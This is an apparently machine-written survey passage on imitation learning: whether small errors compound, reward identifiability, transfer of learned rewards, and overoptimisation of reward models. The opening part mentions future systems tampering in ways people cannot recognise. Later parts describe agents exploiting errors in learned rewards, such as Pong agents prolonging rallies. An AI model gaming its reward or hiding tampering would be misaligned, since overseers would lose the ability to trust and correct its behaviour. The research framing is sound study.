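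The judgements depend on the quality of the imagined trajectories. A learned model can be wrong in ways that an agent exploits, and a person watching an imagined clip may not be able to tell. Realism also conflicts with informativeness, because a method restricted to realistic trajectories may never show the person the unusual states where a label would help most. In the racing game, however, where training and test conditions were similar, ReQueST worked best when every trajectory had to be possible under the model. Reddy and colleagues add that people may find less realistic trajectories difficult to interpret and label.

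Some dangers also arise with little warning. An agent can learn to avoid a cliff from clips of the approach to it, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. For such cases, Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the model on plastic cups and hoping it generalises.

Finally, a person may misjudge even an accurate clip. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could meaningfully evaluate an agent that manages public transport or a long course of drug treatment. The contractors could see the agent touch a block, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise.

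## Do small errors compound once the learner leaves the demonstrated states?

Human judgements, learner rollouts, resets and disturbances all take more effort than copying recorded actions. For a team that only wants a good policy, they are worth the extra effort if copying fails. The usual reason to expect copying to fail is that small errors compound.

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, a learner makes a mistake with probability 1% at each step, and every step off course costs one point. If the learner corrects each mistake at once, it loses 1 point on average. If its first mistake is irreversible, as in the ditch, a mistake at step 1 costs 100 points, a first mistake at step 2 costs 99, and so on. Weighting each cost by its probability gives an average loss of

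0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 0.99² × 98 + … ≈ 37 points.

Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 20 doubles the loss from correctable mistakes, from 0.1 to 0.2 points, but nearly quadruples the loss from an irreversible one, from 0.53 to 1.97 points.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) restates a general bound of this kind that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If the learner's action differs from a deterministic expert's with probability ε at each of T steps, the loss is at most on the order of εT², and never more than T. In the example, the learner loses 37 points when mistakes are irreversible, which is below this bound's 100. When mistakes can be corrected, it loses 1 point, which matches DAgger's bound of uTε. Here u is the most points a mistake can lose if the expert then takes over, and it equals 1 in this case.

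The T² bound depends on the learner's error rate but doesn't determine what that rate will be after training. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss perfectly after a single demonstration. The example proves that a learner with a fixed error rate can incur quadratic loss, but behaviour cloning doesn't have that error rate in this case.

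### What the expert's answers and the dynamics add

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore ask how much the best possible learner must lose after N demonstrations in a task with S states. Cloning loses at most on the order of ST²/N, because demonstrations miss rare states. A state that comes up in one episode out of N is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. The learner has to guess in the missing states, so its error rate is about S/N, which the T² bound multiplies by T².

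In the worst case, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even one that runs in the environment for N episodes and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches. The learner can only ask about states it reaches, and in a state it has never seen, it knows neither the expert's choice nor where the actions lead. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task in which such states force the learner into compounding errors.

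Knowing the dynamics helps. MIMIC-MD, a method for this setting, copies the expert in every state that the demonstrations contain. In the remaining states, it chooses actions that bring the learner's visitation distribution as close as possible to the expert's. Similarly, a driver who knows how the car responds can work out how to get back onto the road without having seen anyone do it.

For a deterministic expert, MIMIC-MD's loss is at most on the order of the smaller of ST√T/N and T√(S/N). With S = 50 states, T = 100 steps and N = 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is 50 points for cloning and 5 for MIMIC-MD. No learner that knows the dynamics can guarantee a loss below about 0.5 points.

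This is a strong argument for using a simulator, as most inverse reinforcement learning methods do. In the worst case, knowing the environment's dynamics reduces the learner's loss, while querying the expert does not. However, the proof assumes exact dynamics and a finite number of states. A learned model is only approximate, and it has no guarantee of accuracy in rare states.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

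*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) focuses on the chance that a trajectory contains at least one disagreement with the expert, which may be a better measure than errors per step. For the learner that errs 1% of the time, this chance is 63% over 100 steps. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most R times this chance.

Distribution shift does not affect the calculation if we count whole trajectories on which the learner ever disagrees with the expert. Until they first disagree, the learner and a deterministic expert have the same chance of reaching each state. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the learner's own trajectories as on the expert's, which are the only ones the learner has.

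Foster and colleagues then show that an ordinary training method controls this chance. It minimises the log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded steps, which makes the recorded trajectories as likely as possible. Given n demonstrations and a set of |Π| candidate policies, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, this is 0.14, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

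The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates, which is the realizable case.
- The total reward must stay within R as the task grows. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T.
- The logarithm of the number of candidates must not grow with the task. This holds when one network chooses the actions at every step. If each step has its own policy, the logarithm grows with T and the quadratic bound returns.
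- The expert must be deterministic. If it acts at random and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T², and querying the expert doesn't avoid this.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, when each step is worth up to one point, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of T/n. This holds even for a task with two states and two candidate policies, where mistakes are easy to undo, the dynamics are known and the learner can query the expert. DAgger therefore has no general advantage over cloning when the same policy is used at every step, although it can still help when each step has its own policy.

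Foster and colleagues tested this by training cloned policies on the simulated walking robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, changing the task length and scaling the reward so that its total stayed comparable. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss did not depend on task length in Walker2d and fell slightly with task length in BeamRider. This is the most direct evidence against compounding, because the experiments varied task length directly. But the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a cloned network can probably represent well, and a longer walk mostly repeats the same movements. They acknowledge that misspecification and the geometry of a task may matter in practice.

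### Three regimes and the trouble with benchmarks

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) focuses on misspecification, using the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner that sees the previous action can predict the recorded one almost perfectly by repeating it. When the learner drives, its own previous action becomes the input, so if it brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

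They divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited demonstrations:

- In the *easy* regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy. With enough data, its error falls to zero and nothing is left to compound.
- In the *hard* regime, it can't, and it reaches states that the expert never visits. Loss on the order of εT² is then unavoidable in the worst case without repeated access to the expert.
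- In the *Goldilocks* regime, the learner can't represent the expert either, but the expert visits every state the learner visits, if only rarely. No state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert.

In the Goldilocks regime, cloning loses at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With 100 steps, an error of 0.001 and a u of 2, the loss is at most 0.8 points if C is 4, and at most 10 points, the full quadratic value, if C is 50. The ditch example falls in the hard regime whenever the learner can't copy the expert, because the careful driver never enters the ditch, which makes C infinite.

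Spencor and colleagues propose a method called ALICE to remove the factor C. It runs the learner in a simulator, estimates how much more often the learner visits each demonstrated state than the expert does, and gives those states correspondingly more weight in the next round of cloning. If the estimates are accurate, the bound falls to uTε, where ε is now the reweighted error. ALICE needs rollouts but not a reward function or an expert to query. Its guarantee fails when the learner reaches states missing from the demonstrations, because there is no data there to reweight.

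They also ran plain behaviour cloning on common benchmarks, using 25 expert trajectories and seven random seeds. The table shows average returns and their spread.

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 |
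| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 |

Cloning came close to the expert on every task except Ant, where it scored a fifth less and its results varied widely. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which other researchers had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. They conclude that these benchmarks fall in the easy regime and cannot show whether a method prevents compounding. ALICE also had no room to improve on cloning in these benchmarks, so the case for ALICE is theoretical.

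This criticism affects much of the evidence for rollouts, which comes from the same simulated robots. A method that beats cloning on Hopper with one demonstration may be making better use of scarce data, which is useful but different from preventing errors from compounding. Researchers can also make a benchmark harder by adding random actions, as in the tests of FILTER. Such tests show that a method copes with disturbances, but not how often disturbances occur in real tasks.

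Spencer and colleagues ask for benchmarks with a shared expert or a fixed set of demonstrations, and with a learner that differs from the expert in adjustable ways. The benchmarks would measure how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner visits. They would scale scores between the results of carefully tuned versions of cloning and DAgger, instead of between random behaviour and the expert.

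### Continuous actions

The strongest evidence that small errors compound comes from tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner's error when it acts can be exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations. This can happen even when the environment and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when the actions are fixed in advance.

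The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner can't tell apart. A simplified version has two vehicles whose distance from the centre of the lane halves at each step if nobody steers. A steering command of 1 moves vehicle A one unit to the right and vehicle B one unit to the left. Expert A steers by −0.8 times the distance and expert B by +0.8 times, so at each step either car crosses the centre and ends up at 30% of its previous distance. If a learner drives vehicle B the way expert A drives vehicle A, the distance instead grows by 30% at each step, and an error of 1 millimetre becomes about 19 centimetres in 20 steps.

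If the vehicles stay almost exactly in the centre throughout the experts' recordings, the learner can't tell from them which vehicle is which. In this simplified version, the learner could avoid the danger by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out with a construction in which a learner that does nothing fails to match the expert's recorded actions, and a learner that matches them destabilises one of the two systems.

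They prove that the learner's loss when it acts on its own is at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε, up to a fixed cap, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the achievable error on the demonstrations. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, keeping the loss constant when the task grows from 100 steps to 200 would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

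This lower bound covers every method that uses only the expert's data, including offline inverse reinforcement learning. It holds even if the learner knows the true reward, so a better reward function alone does not solve the problem. But the bound applies only to simple policies, which react smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, since a learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

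In a simulation of their hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which can represent more complicated distributions of actions, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time helped further. Yet sending no commands or random ones eventually did better than every learned policy, because the resulting errors did not accumulate.

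They also show that if the environment itself may be unstable, exponential loss is unavoidable for any method that only observes the expert, whatever kind of policy it trains. They find that plain cloning limits the compounding if the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The second result supports collecting exploratory data, as DART does by adding noise.

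### Acting several steps at a time

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 result on committing to a chunk of several actions relies on stability, because the environment has to absorb a small error before the learner can react badly to it. Goyal (2026) restates this condition in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. If disturbances shrink to a fraction ρ of their size at each step, a chunk must last at least a constant divided by log(1/ρ) steps. With a constant of 3, the minimum is 5 steps when ρ is 0.5 and 29 when ρ is 0.9.

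Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*. They assume that a deviation doesn't grow by itself and that the policy's reaction to it is no larger than the deviation. Ordinary cloning can then double the deviation at each step, because the original deviation persists and the reaction adds another of the same size. With chunks of k actions, all k actions react to the deviation at the start of the chunk, so the total grows at most (k + 1)-fold per chunk. Over 20 steps, doubling gives a factor of about a million, while two chunks of ten actions give at most 11², or 121.

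A policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation k steps old has the same bound. The advantage therefore comes from relying on earlier states, where less error has built up, rather than from making fewer decisions. The type of command also affects how errors grow. If each command sets a target position that the robot reaches almost at once, errors add up instead of multiplying, and the loss of ordinary cloning grows with T².

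Lazzati and colleagues tested this on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that used only the current observation succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. On some other tasks, chunked policies did better than delayed ones. Compounding explains only part of these gains. People also pause during demonstrations, for example to check their grip on a drawer handle, and the current observation doesn't show how long a pause has lasted.

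Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tried to separate the two effects. They kept the task the same and varied the number of actions a robot executes between observations from 1 to 15. This number is a different horizon from the task length in the bounds above. On a simulated furniture task, they used a scripted expert that reacts only to what the learner can see. With 100 demonstrations, executing four actions between observations worked best, which suggests compounding. With 200 or more, observing after every action worked best.

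They also added three rounds of 40 expert corrections, each starting where the learner had begun to fail. This barely changed the best number of actions, while switching to an expert with hidden plans and pauses changed it a lot. They conclude that compounding is a secondary influence once data are reasonably plentiful. However, the best number of actions measures compounding only indirectly, because a policy can suffer from compounding even when longer chunks don't improve its performance.

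Goyal measured directly how errors grow on 12 simulated manipulation tasks by disturbing one action and tracking how far the robot's path moved from the undisturbed one. When the remaining actions stayed fixed, the deviation on each task clearly shrank over 24 steps in at most 5.5% of measurements and clearly grew in 3% to 31%. In the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Replanning at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

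Over the first eight steps alone, the share with clear growth was much higher, at 40% to 85%. Deviations typically grew quickly and then levelled off. This is evidence against the idea that errors reliably decay or that they grow exponentially throughout a task. The study is a single-author preprint. It examines single disturbances, so it can't show whether repeated errors accumulate.

### Why the results are compatible

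The theoretical results differ in their assumptions:

| Result | Can the learner represent the expert? | Actions | Recovery from mistakes | Measure of error | Worst-case loss grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Not required | Discrete | None assumed | Wrong actions per step | T² |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | Yes, with a separate policy for each step | Discrete | None assumed | Wrong actions per step | T², or at most T√T with known dynamics |
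| Foster and colleagues | Yes, with one policy for all steps | Discrete | None assumed | Log loss | T, or not at all if total reward is bounded |
| Spencer and colleagues, Goldilocks regime with ALICE | No | Discrete | A mistake costs at most u | Wrong actions, reweighted | T |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Yes | Continuous | Disturbances fade, but the dynamics are unknown | Distance between actions | An exponential, up to a cap |

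Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. If the chance of any mistake in a trajectory stays at 14%, the error rate per step must fall as the task length T grows, which cancels one factor of T. This cancellation doesn't occur in Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis because the learner has a separate policy for each step and can't use data from one step to learn about the next.

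Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't carry over to deterministic continuous actions because it counts any difference between the learner's action and the expert's as an error. A learner whose steering angle is always off by a thousandth of a degree disagrees with the expert at every step, so the bound is no better than the maximum loss. Simchowitz and colleagues show that even in simple problems, the learner's actions may never exactly match the expert's, although the average distance between them falls as 1/n. Rounding the angles to a grid would restore agreement, but the rounding error can compound.

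The exponential lower bound describes the worst member of a family of tasks built to be hard, and an ordinary walking robot need not resemble it. Cloning can therefore succeed on Walker2d, which has continuous actions, without contradicting the bound. But good results on a few robots don't show that a new one is safe from compounding errors.

### What to measure for a particular task

Error on held-out demonstrations is the easiest to measure, but low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs, as Gao and colleagues note. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) gives a bound on a robot's chance of failure that depends on the held-out error multiplied by how strongly the robot's motor controller amplifies mistakes. A robot with a stiff, lightly damped controller can therefore fail more often than one with a softer controller and a higher held-out error.

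Held-out error is more useful when a team tracks it while adding demonstrations and enlarging the network. If the error keeps falling towards zero, the task is probably in the easy regime. If it levels off, the learner may be missing information that the expert has. The next step is then to estimate how much more often the learner visits each state than the expert does.

A direct test of compounding would compare the learner's error rate on the demonstrations with its error rate in the states it reaches when it acts. If both are 1%, leaving the demonstrated states does little harm. If the second is 20%, the learner is reaching states it can't handle. Measuring the second rate requires an expert to label those states.

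Varying the task length with the policy held fixed shows how much such errors add to the loss. A loss that doubles when the task length doubles suggests correctable mistakes, while one that quadruples suggests irreversible ones. Errors must be rare for this test to work, because the loss can't exceed the length of the task. In the irreversible example at the start of this section, going from 100 steps to 200 only triples the loss, from 37 points to 114. Retraining at each length with the same number of demonstrations, as Foster and colleagues did, would also show whether longer recordings reduce the error rate.

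Disturbing single actions, as Goyal did, shows where in a task errors grow. Measurements should continue until the growth stops, because over a short window a temporary deviation can look like exponential growth.

All these measurements except held-out error require running the learner in the environment or an accurate simulator. A hospital with only its records can check whether held-out error falls as it adds data, but it would have to assume that the learner's mistakes are correctable.

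## Does a learned reward stay correct on states it was not fitted to?

The imitation claim is that the learner matches the expert in the environment where it trained. This is enough for a team that deploys its policy there, and the team can discard the reward after training. Reusing the reward for another car or another city requires the stronger transfer claim, that optimising the learned reward from scratch under new conditions produces the behaviour the expert would want there.

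Good imitation is weak evidence that a learned reward will stay correct on new states. In guided cost learning, for instance, the pouring robot did much worse after the researchers moved the cup and trained a new policy on the old reward.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects the transfer claim to the Lucas critique in economics. A model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when a government changes its policy, because people then decide differently. Predicting the new decisions requires people's actual reward, and a reward that explains their past behaviour may not be enough.

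### How the old road gets into the reward

Reward shaping is one reason why a reward can explain behaviour perfectly and still fail elsewhere. It adds to each step the change in some score Φ attached to the states:

shaped reward = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms telescope along a trajectory, as they did in IQ-Learn, and leave only the score of the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method given only optimal behaviour cannot in general tell these rewards apart.

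Shaping causes trouble when the shaped reward depends only on the state and action, because it then includes the score of the state the action originally led to. Suppose the trip in the road and ditch example never ends and γ is 0.9. Under good driving, the total discounted reward is 0 from the road and −10 from the ditch. With these totals as Φ, the shaped reward is −9 for swerving and 0 for everything else, including sitting in the ditch. This reward works perfectly on the original road, because the learner never swerves.

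If the road now bends, going straight leads into the ditch and turning the wheel keeps the car on the road. The shaped reward still subtracts 9 points for turning the wheel and nothing for being in the ditch, so a new learner drives straight into the ditch. The original reward of −1 per step in the ditch would have taught it to turn.

### What an expert's choices can identify

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy, for an expert who earns a bonus for randomness with weight λ. If the expert chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the reward must have the form

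r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′)),

where v assigns any number at all to each state. Every choice of v gives exactly one reward, under which π is optimal and v is the value of each state. The road example has two states and two actions, and so four rewards to find. The policy supplies one independent probability per state, which leaves two numbers undetermined. In general, one number per state stays undetermined however long anyone watches the expert.

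The ambiguity arises because a choice reflects both an action's immediate reward and the value of where it leads. Suppose a driver takes a bridge rather than a tunnel 69% of the time, and each route ends one step later at a different car park. Let x be the reward for driving over the bridge minus the reward for driving through the tunnel, and let y be the same difference between their car parks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the driver's log-odds of taking the bridge are x + 0.9y, which equals ln(69/31), or about 0.8. The driver may prefer the bridge itself (x = 0.8, y = 0), or may prefer the tunnel but take the bridge to reach its car park (x = −1, y = 2). If a new road later connects both routes to the same car park, the driver would still take the bridge 69% of the time under the first reward, but only 27% of the time under the second.

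Observing a second driver with the same reward but less patience can determine x and y. If this driver's discount factor is 0.5 and they take the two routes equally often, then x + 0.5y = 0. The two equations together give x = −1 and y = 2. Observing the first driver after the new road opens would also work, because the choice would then depend on x alone.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Take two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, or different dynamics. Let E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if

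w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or u is constant. Two identical environments fail this test, since any w equal to u satisfies the equation.

Nearly identical environments can pass the test and still be useless in practice. An error of 0.01 in one driver's log-odds moves the estimate of y by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. The theory also requires each expert's exact action probabilities and assumes that people discount the future exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier identifiability results also assume exponential discounting.

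*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing more experts does not always help when the reward depends on variables that the agent's actions do not influence, such as the weather. For example, if drivers simply enjoy sunshine, their choices cannot reveal it.

### When one environment is enough

A single environment is sometimes enough to infer rewards. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study maximum entropy experts in tasks with a known number of steps, a single starting state and deterministic dynamics. In these tasks, the frequency of each trajectory always determines its total reward, up to a constant. For example, if a commuter takes three routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, we can infer that each route is worth about one point more than the next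 most common one.

Splitting those totals into rewards for individual steps is harder. Without discounting, each total is the sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, multiplied by the number of times the trajectory visits that pair. These equations have a unique solution only if the trajectories vary enough. For example, if every route crosses the river exactly once, the choice between routes can't reveal the reward for crossing.

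A fixed end to the task helps because the last choice reflects only the immediate reward and any known final reward, while earlier choices also reflect future rewards. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and prove that the expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. If the expert cannot reach a state, that state's reward cannot be identified.

Random dynamics can also make it impossible to infer the reward of states the expert does reach. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. One reward is the same everywhere, and another gives 10 extra points in a single state. The expert acts at random under both, so no amount of observation can distinguish them, although they would lead to very different behaviour in environments where actions affect the next state.

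### AIRL's state-only reward

AIRL is designed to separate its reward g from this kind of shaping. In the version meant for transfer, g depends only on the state, so it cannot encode where each action led in the training environment. In the bend example, a state-only reward has to give a low value to being in the ditch rather than to turning the wheel.

Fu and colleagues prove that such a reward leads to optimal behaviour under any dynamics if three conditions hold:

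- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state, and produces an optimal policy in the training environment.
- The training dynamics are "decomposable". This means that, given the sum of a function of the current state and a function of the next, one can separate the two.

They also prove a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend on the state alone.

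The AIRL researchers generated demonstrations with a program trained on the true reward. They compared the learned reward directly with the true one in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, and report recovering it exactly. They also learned rewards in continuous control tasks, then optimised them again under significantly different dynamics. There the state-only reward led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour, while GAIL and other inverse methods failed. When the dynamics did not change, GAIL and AIRL performed about equally well, so imitation scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

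This is good evidence that removing shaping matters, but the conditions are hard to meet. Many real objectives depend on actions, such as saving fuel or not gripping a cup too hard, and a state-only reward can express them only if the state records their effects. Restricting rewards to states doesn't guarantee identification either, since Kim and colleagues' counterexample involves two state-only rewards. *oIRL* (2020), which builds on AIRL, more cautiously credits adversarial methods with "some success" in separating rewards from dynamics.

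### What a change of dynamics costs

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the damage when the expert's environment differs from the learner's and the learner doesn't know it. The learner fits its reward by matching the expert's state visits in its own environment. Compared with a learner whose demonstrations come from the right environment, it loses at most

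γR/(1 − γ)² × d,

where R is the largest size of the reward. To find d, add up the absolute differences in next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest sum. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 9, when the worst possible loss is 20. With γ = 0.99 it is 990, far above the worst possible loss of 200, so it guarantees nothing. They show that the bound is tight, so a better analysis could not improve it in general.

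Viano and colleagues object to fitting the reward in a simulator that resembles the expert's environment and then transferring it, because if nobody knows the expert's dynamics, nobody can tell which of several simulators gives the right reward. They instead train the learner against an opponent that perturbs the dynamics within a set limit. They report more stable performance than the standard method when the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's.

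When both environments are known from data, statistical error remains. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a source environment with expert records and a target environment with ordinary ones. They remove the ambiguity of the reward by assumption, for instance by setting in advance the reward for giving no treatment.

Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations together, rather than fitting a reward to the source data, freezing it and then planning in the target. With a frozen reward, the fitted values never satisfy the source equations exactly, and the remaining discrepancy enters the reward, where planning adds it up over future steps. Near the solution, solving the equations together amounts to calculating how far the source discrepancy distorts the reward and cancelling that distortion in the target equations.

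The test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatments, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The table gives mean squared errors, except in the last row, for the setting where the target policy acts least randomly. The last column shows a variant that starts from the frozen-reward solution and learns a correction.

| Measure | Reward frozen, then planning | Solved together | Correction variant |
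|---|---|---|---|
| Target value of each treatment | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Target value of each state | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Learned reward, on source data | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |
| Shortfall of the final policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The value estimates improved greatly, but the policies hardly did. A policy depends on which treatment ranks highest, so even large errors in the estimates don't change it if the ranking stays the same. The better estimates are still useful for judging how good a treatment plan is. The correction variant more than tripled the reward's error on the source data but produced an equally good policy, so that error doesn't reliably indicate how well a reward transfers. The test was also mild, because the same transitions remained possible under the altered dynamics. The theory requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best target policy visits.

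### Why matching the expert is a poor test of the reward

Adversarial training fits the reward to separate the expert from the current learner. When the two behave identically, every candidate reward gives them the same expected return, so comparing them can't distinguish the true reward from a constant one. This is why GAIL's final discriminator flattens out.

AIRL's reward doesn't flatten out in this way, because its discriminator accounts for the learner's action probabilities. But its training data still narrow as the learner stops swerving. Updates on ditch states nearly stop, while updates on road states keep changing the network that computes the reward for both. The final reward may therefore be well fitted on the road but out of date everywhere else.

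A new policy trained from scratch on this reward starts with nearly random rollouts that end in the ditch, where the reward has gone longest without correction. The policy that trained alongside the reward never had to rely on the finished version there, so its good performance doesn't show that the reward ranks other policies correctly. A better test is to freeze the reward and train several new policies on it.

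### Low average error, large loss

The same problem can arise however the reward was fitted. For example, in a single choice between going straight and swerving, going straight has a true value of 0 and swerving has a true value of −9. In the training data, 99% of the choices are straight and 1% are swerves. A reward model correctly gives 0 for going straight but gives +1 for swerving, which is wrong by 10. Its average error on the data is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which looks small.

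A policy that optimises this model swerves every time and loses 9 points. The model's average error on the new policy's choices is 10, because optimisation has moved the distribution onto the one action where the model was wrong. Testing on held-out data from the original source would not have revealed this error, because those data also contain only 1% swerves.

A low enough average error guarantees a good choice. To reverse the ranking, the errors on the two actions must add up to at least 9, which makes the average error at least 0.09. But if swerves make up only 0.01% of the data, this threshold falls to 0.0009. For any fixed average error above zero, some data set contains so few examples of the bad action that a model with that error can still recommend it.

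For a task of T steps, let ε be the reward's average error on its training data. Let C₁ be the largest ratio between how often the truly best policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain it, and let C₂ be the same ratio for the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The new policy then falls short of the best by at most

Tε(C₁ + C₂).

The learned reward can underrate the best policy by at most TεC₁ and overrate the new one by at most TεC₂. The new policy scores at least as high as the best one under the learned reward, so its true loss is at most Tε(C₁ + C₂). In the example, C₁ is about 1 and C₂ is 100, which gives a bound of about 10, and the actual loss is 9. A team can keep C₁ small by collecting data on good behaviour, but it can't keep C₂ small in advance, because the new policy goes wherever the learned reward is too high. D-REX is exposed to this problem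 because it finishes its reward before it trains the final policy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say that a simple hand-written reward will often lead to behaviour that optimises the reward without satisfying the people who wrote it. They say this difficulty underlies the concerns about misaligned objectives that Amodei and colleagues, among others, raised in 2016. A learned reward may capture the intention better, but it can also be wrong in rare states, and a strong optimiser will tend to find those states. Researchers have answered that a learned reward can be revised, kept as one of several candidates, or applied only in some states.

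### Refitting the reward as the policy changes

Christiano and colleagues keep updating the reward during training. People watch two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. A network learns a reward from these choices, with the preference formula that D-REX later used. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the current reward and produces new clips. In the example above, the first clips of the policy that always swerves would show the error.

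Christiano and colleagues tried training the reward only on comparisons gathered at the start of training, which did worse than collecting them throughout. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers conclude that feedback during training stops the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward.

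The experiment used comparisons rather than demonstrations, so it is relevant to inverse reinforcement learning only because in both, the policy moves to states missing from the data used to fit the reward. Refitting the reward also requires new evidence about those states. Comparisons provide that evidence directly, and the method used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. The InitShift task showed that new rollouts alone do not provide this evidence.

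### Keeping several rewards in play

When many rewards explain the demonstrations, a learner can train a policy that accounts for more than one of them. Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish aligning a reward with the data from aligning it with the task. The reward that best fits the demonstrations can still lead to a policy that fails at the task, especially when demonstrations are few or the environment changes. Their method, PAGAR, keeps every reward whose fitting loss is below a threshold δ. An "antagonist" policy shows how much of each reward is attainable, and the "protagonist", the policy to be deployed, minimises its largest shortfall against the antagonist across these rewards.

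Suppose two rewards, A and B, fit the demonstrations equally well, and three policies earn the following:

| Policy | Under A | Under B | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

A method that selects reward A chooses policy 1, which earns nothing if B is correct. PAGAR chooses policy 3, which gives up 3 points whichever reward is correct. Its success depends on δ. If δ is too low, the set may exclude every reward that suits the task, and if it is too high, the set includes rewards that nobody intended, which the learner then has to guard against.

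Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) take a similar approach with PG-BROIL, which hedges against uncertainty about the reward instead of trying to identify a single correct one. They report that it outperforms existing imitation methods. But hedging can't help if every candidate reward shares the same mistake. Candidates fitted to demonstrations without a ditch may assign the ditch many different rewards, or the network's design may make them all assign it the same wrong one.

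### Using the reward only where it has coverage

Another safeguard is to limit how far the new policy can move from the recorded behaviour. In the two-action example, if the learner maximises the learned reward minus a penalty of weight β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data, the odds of swerving are the recorded odds multiplied by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the policy swerves 2.7% of the time and loses 0.24 points on average. With β = 0.2, it swerves 60% of the time and loses 5.4 points. A strong enough penalty works, as does strong enough pessimism in offline methods, but the penalty also prevents improvements that would take the learner far from the data.

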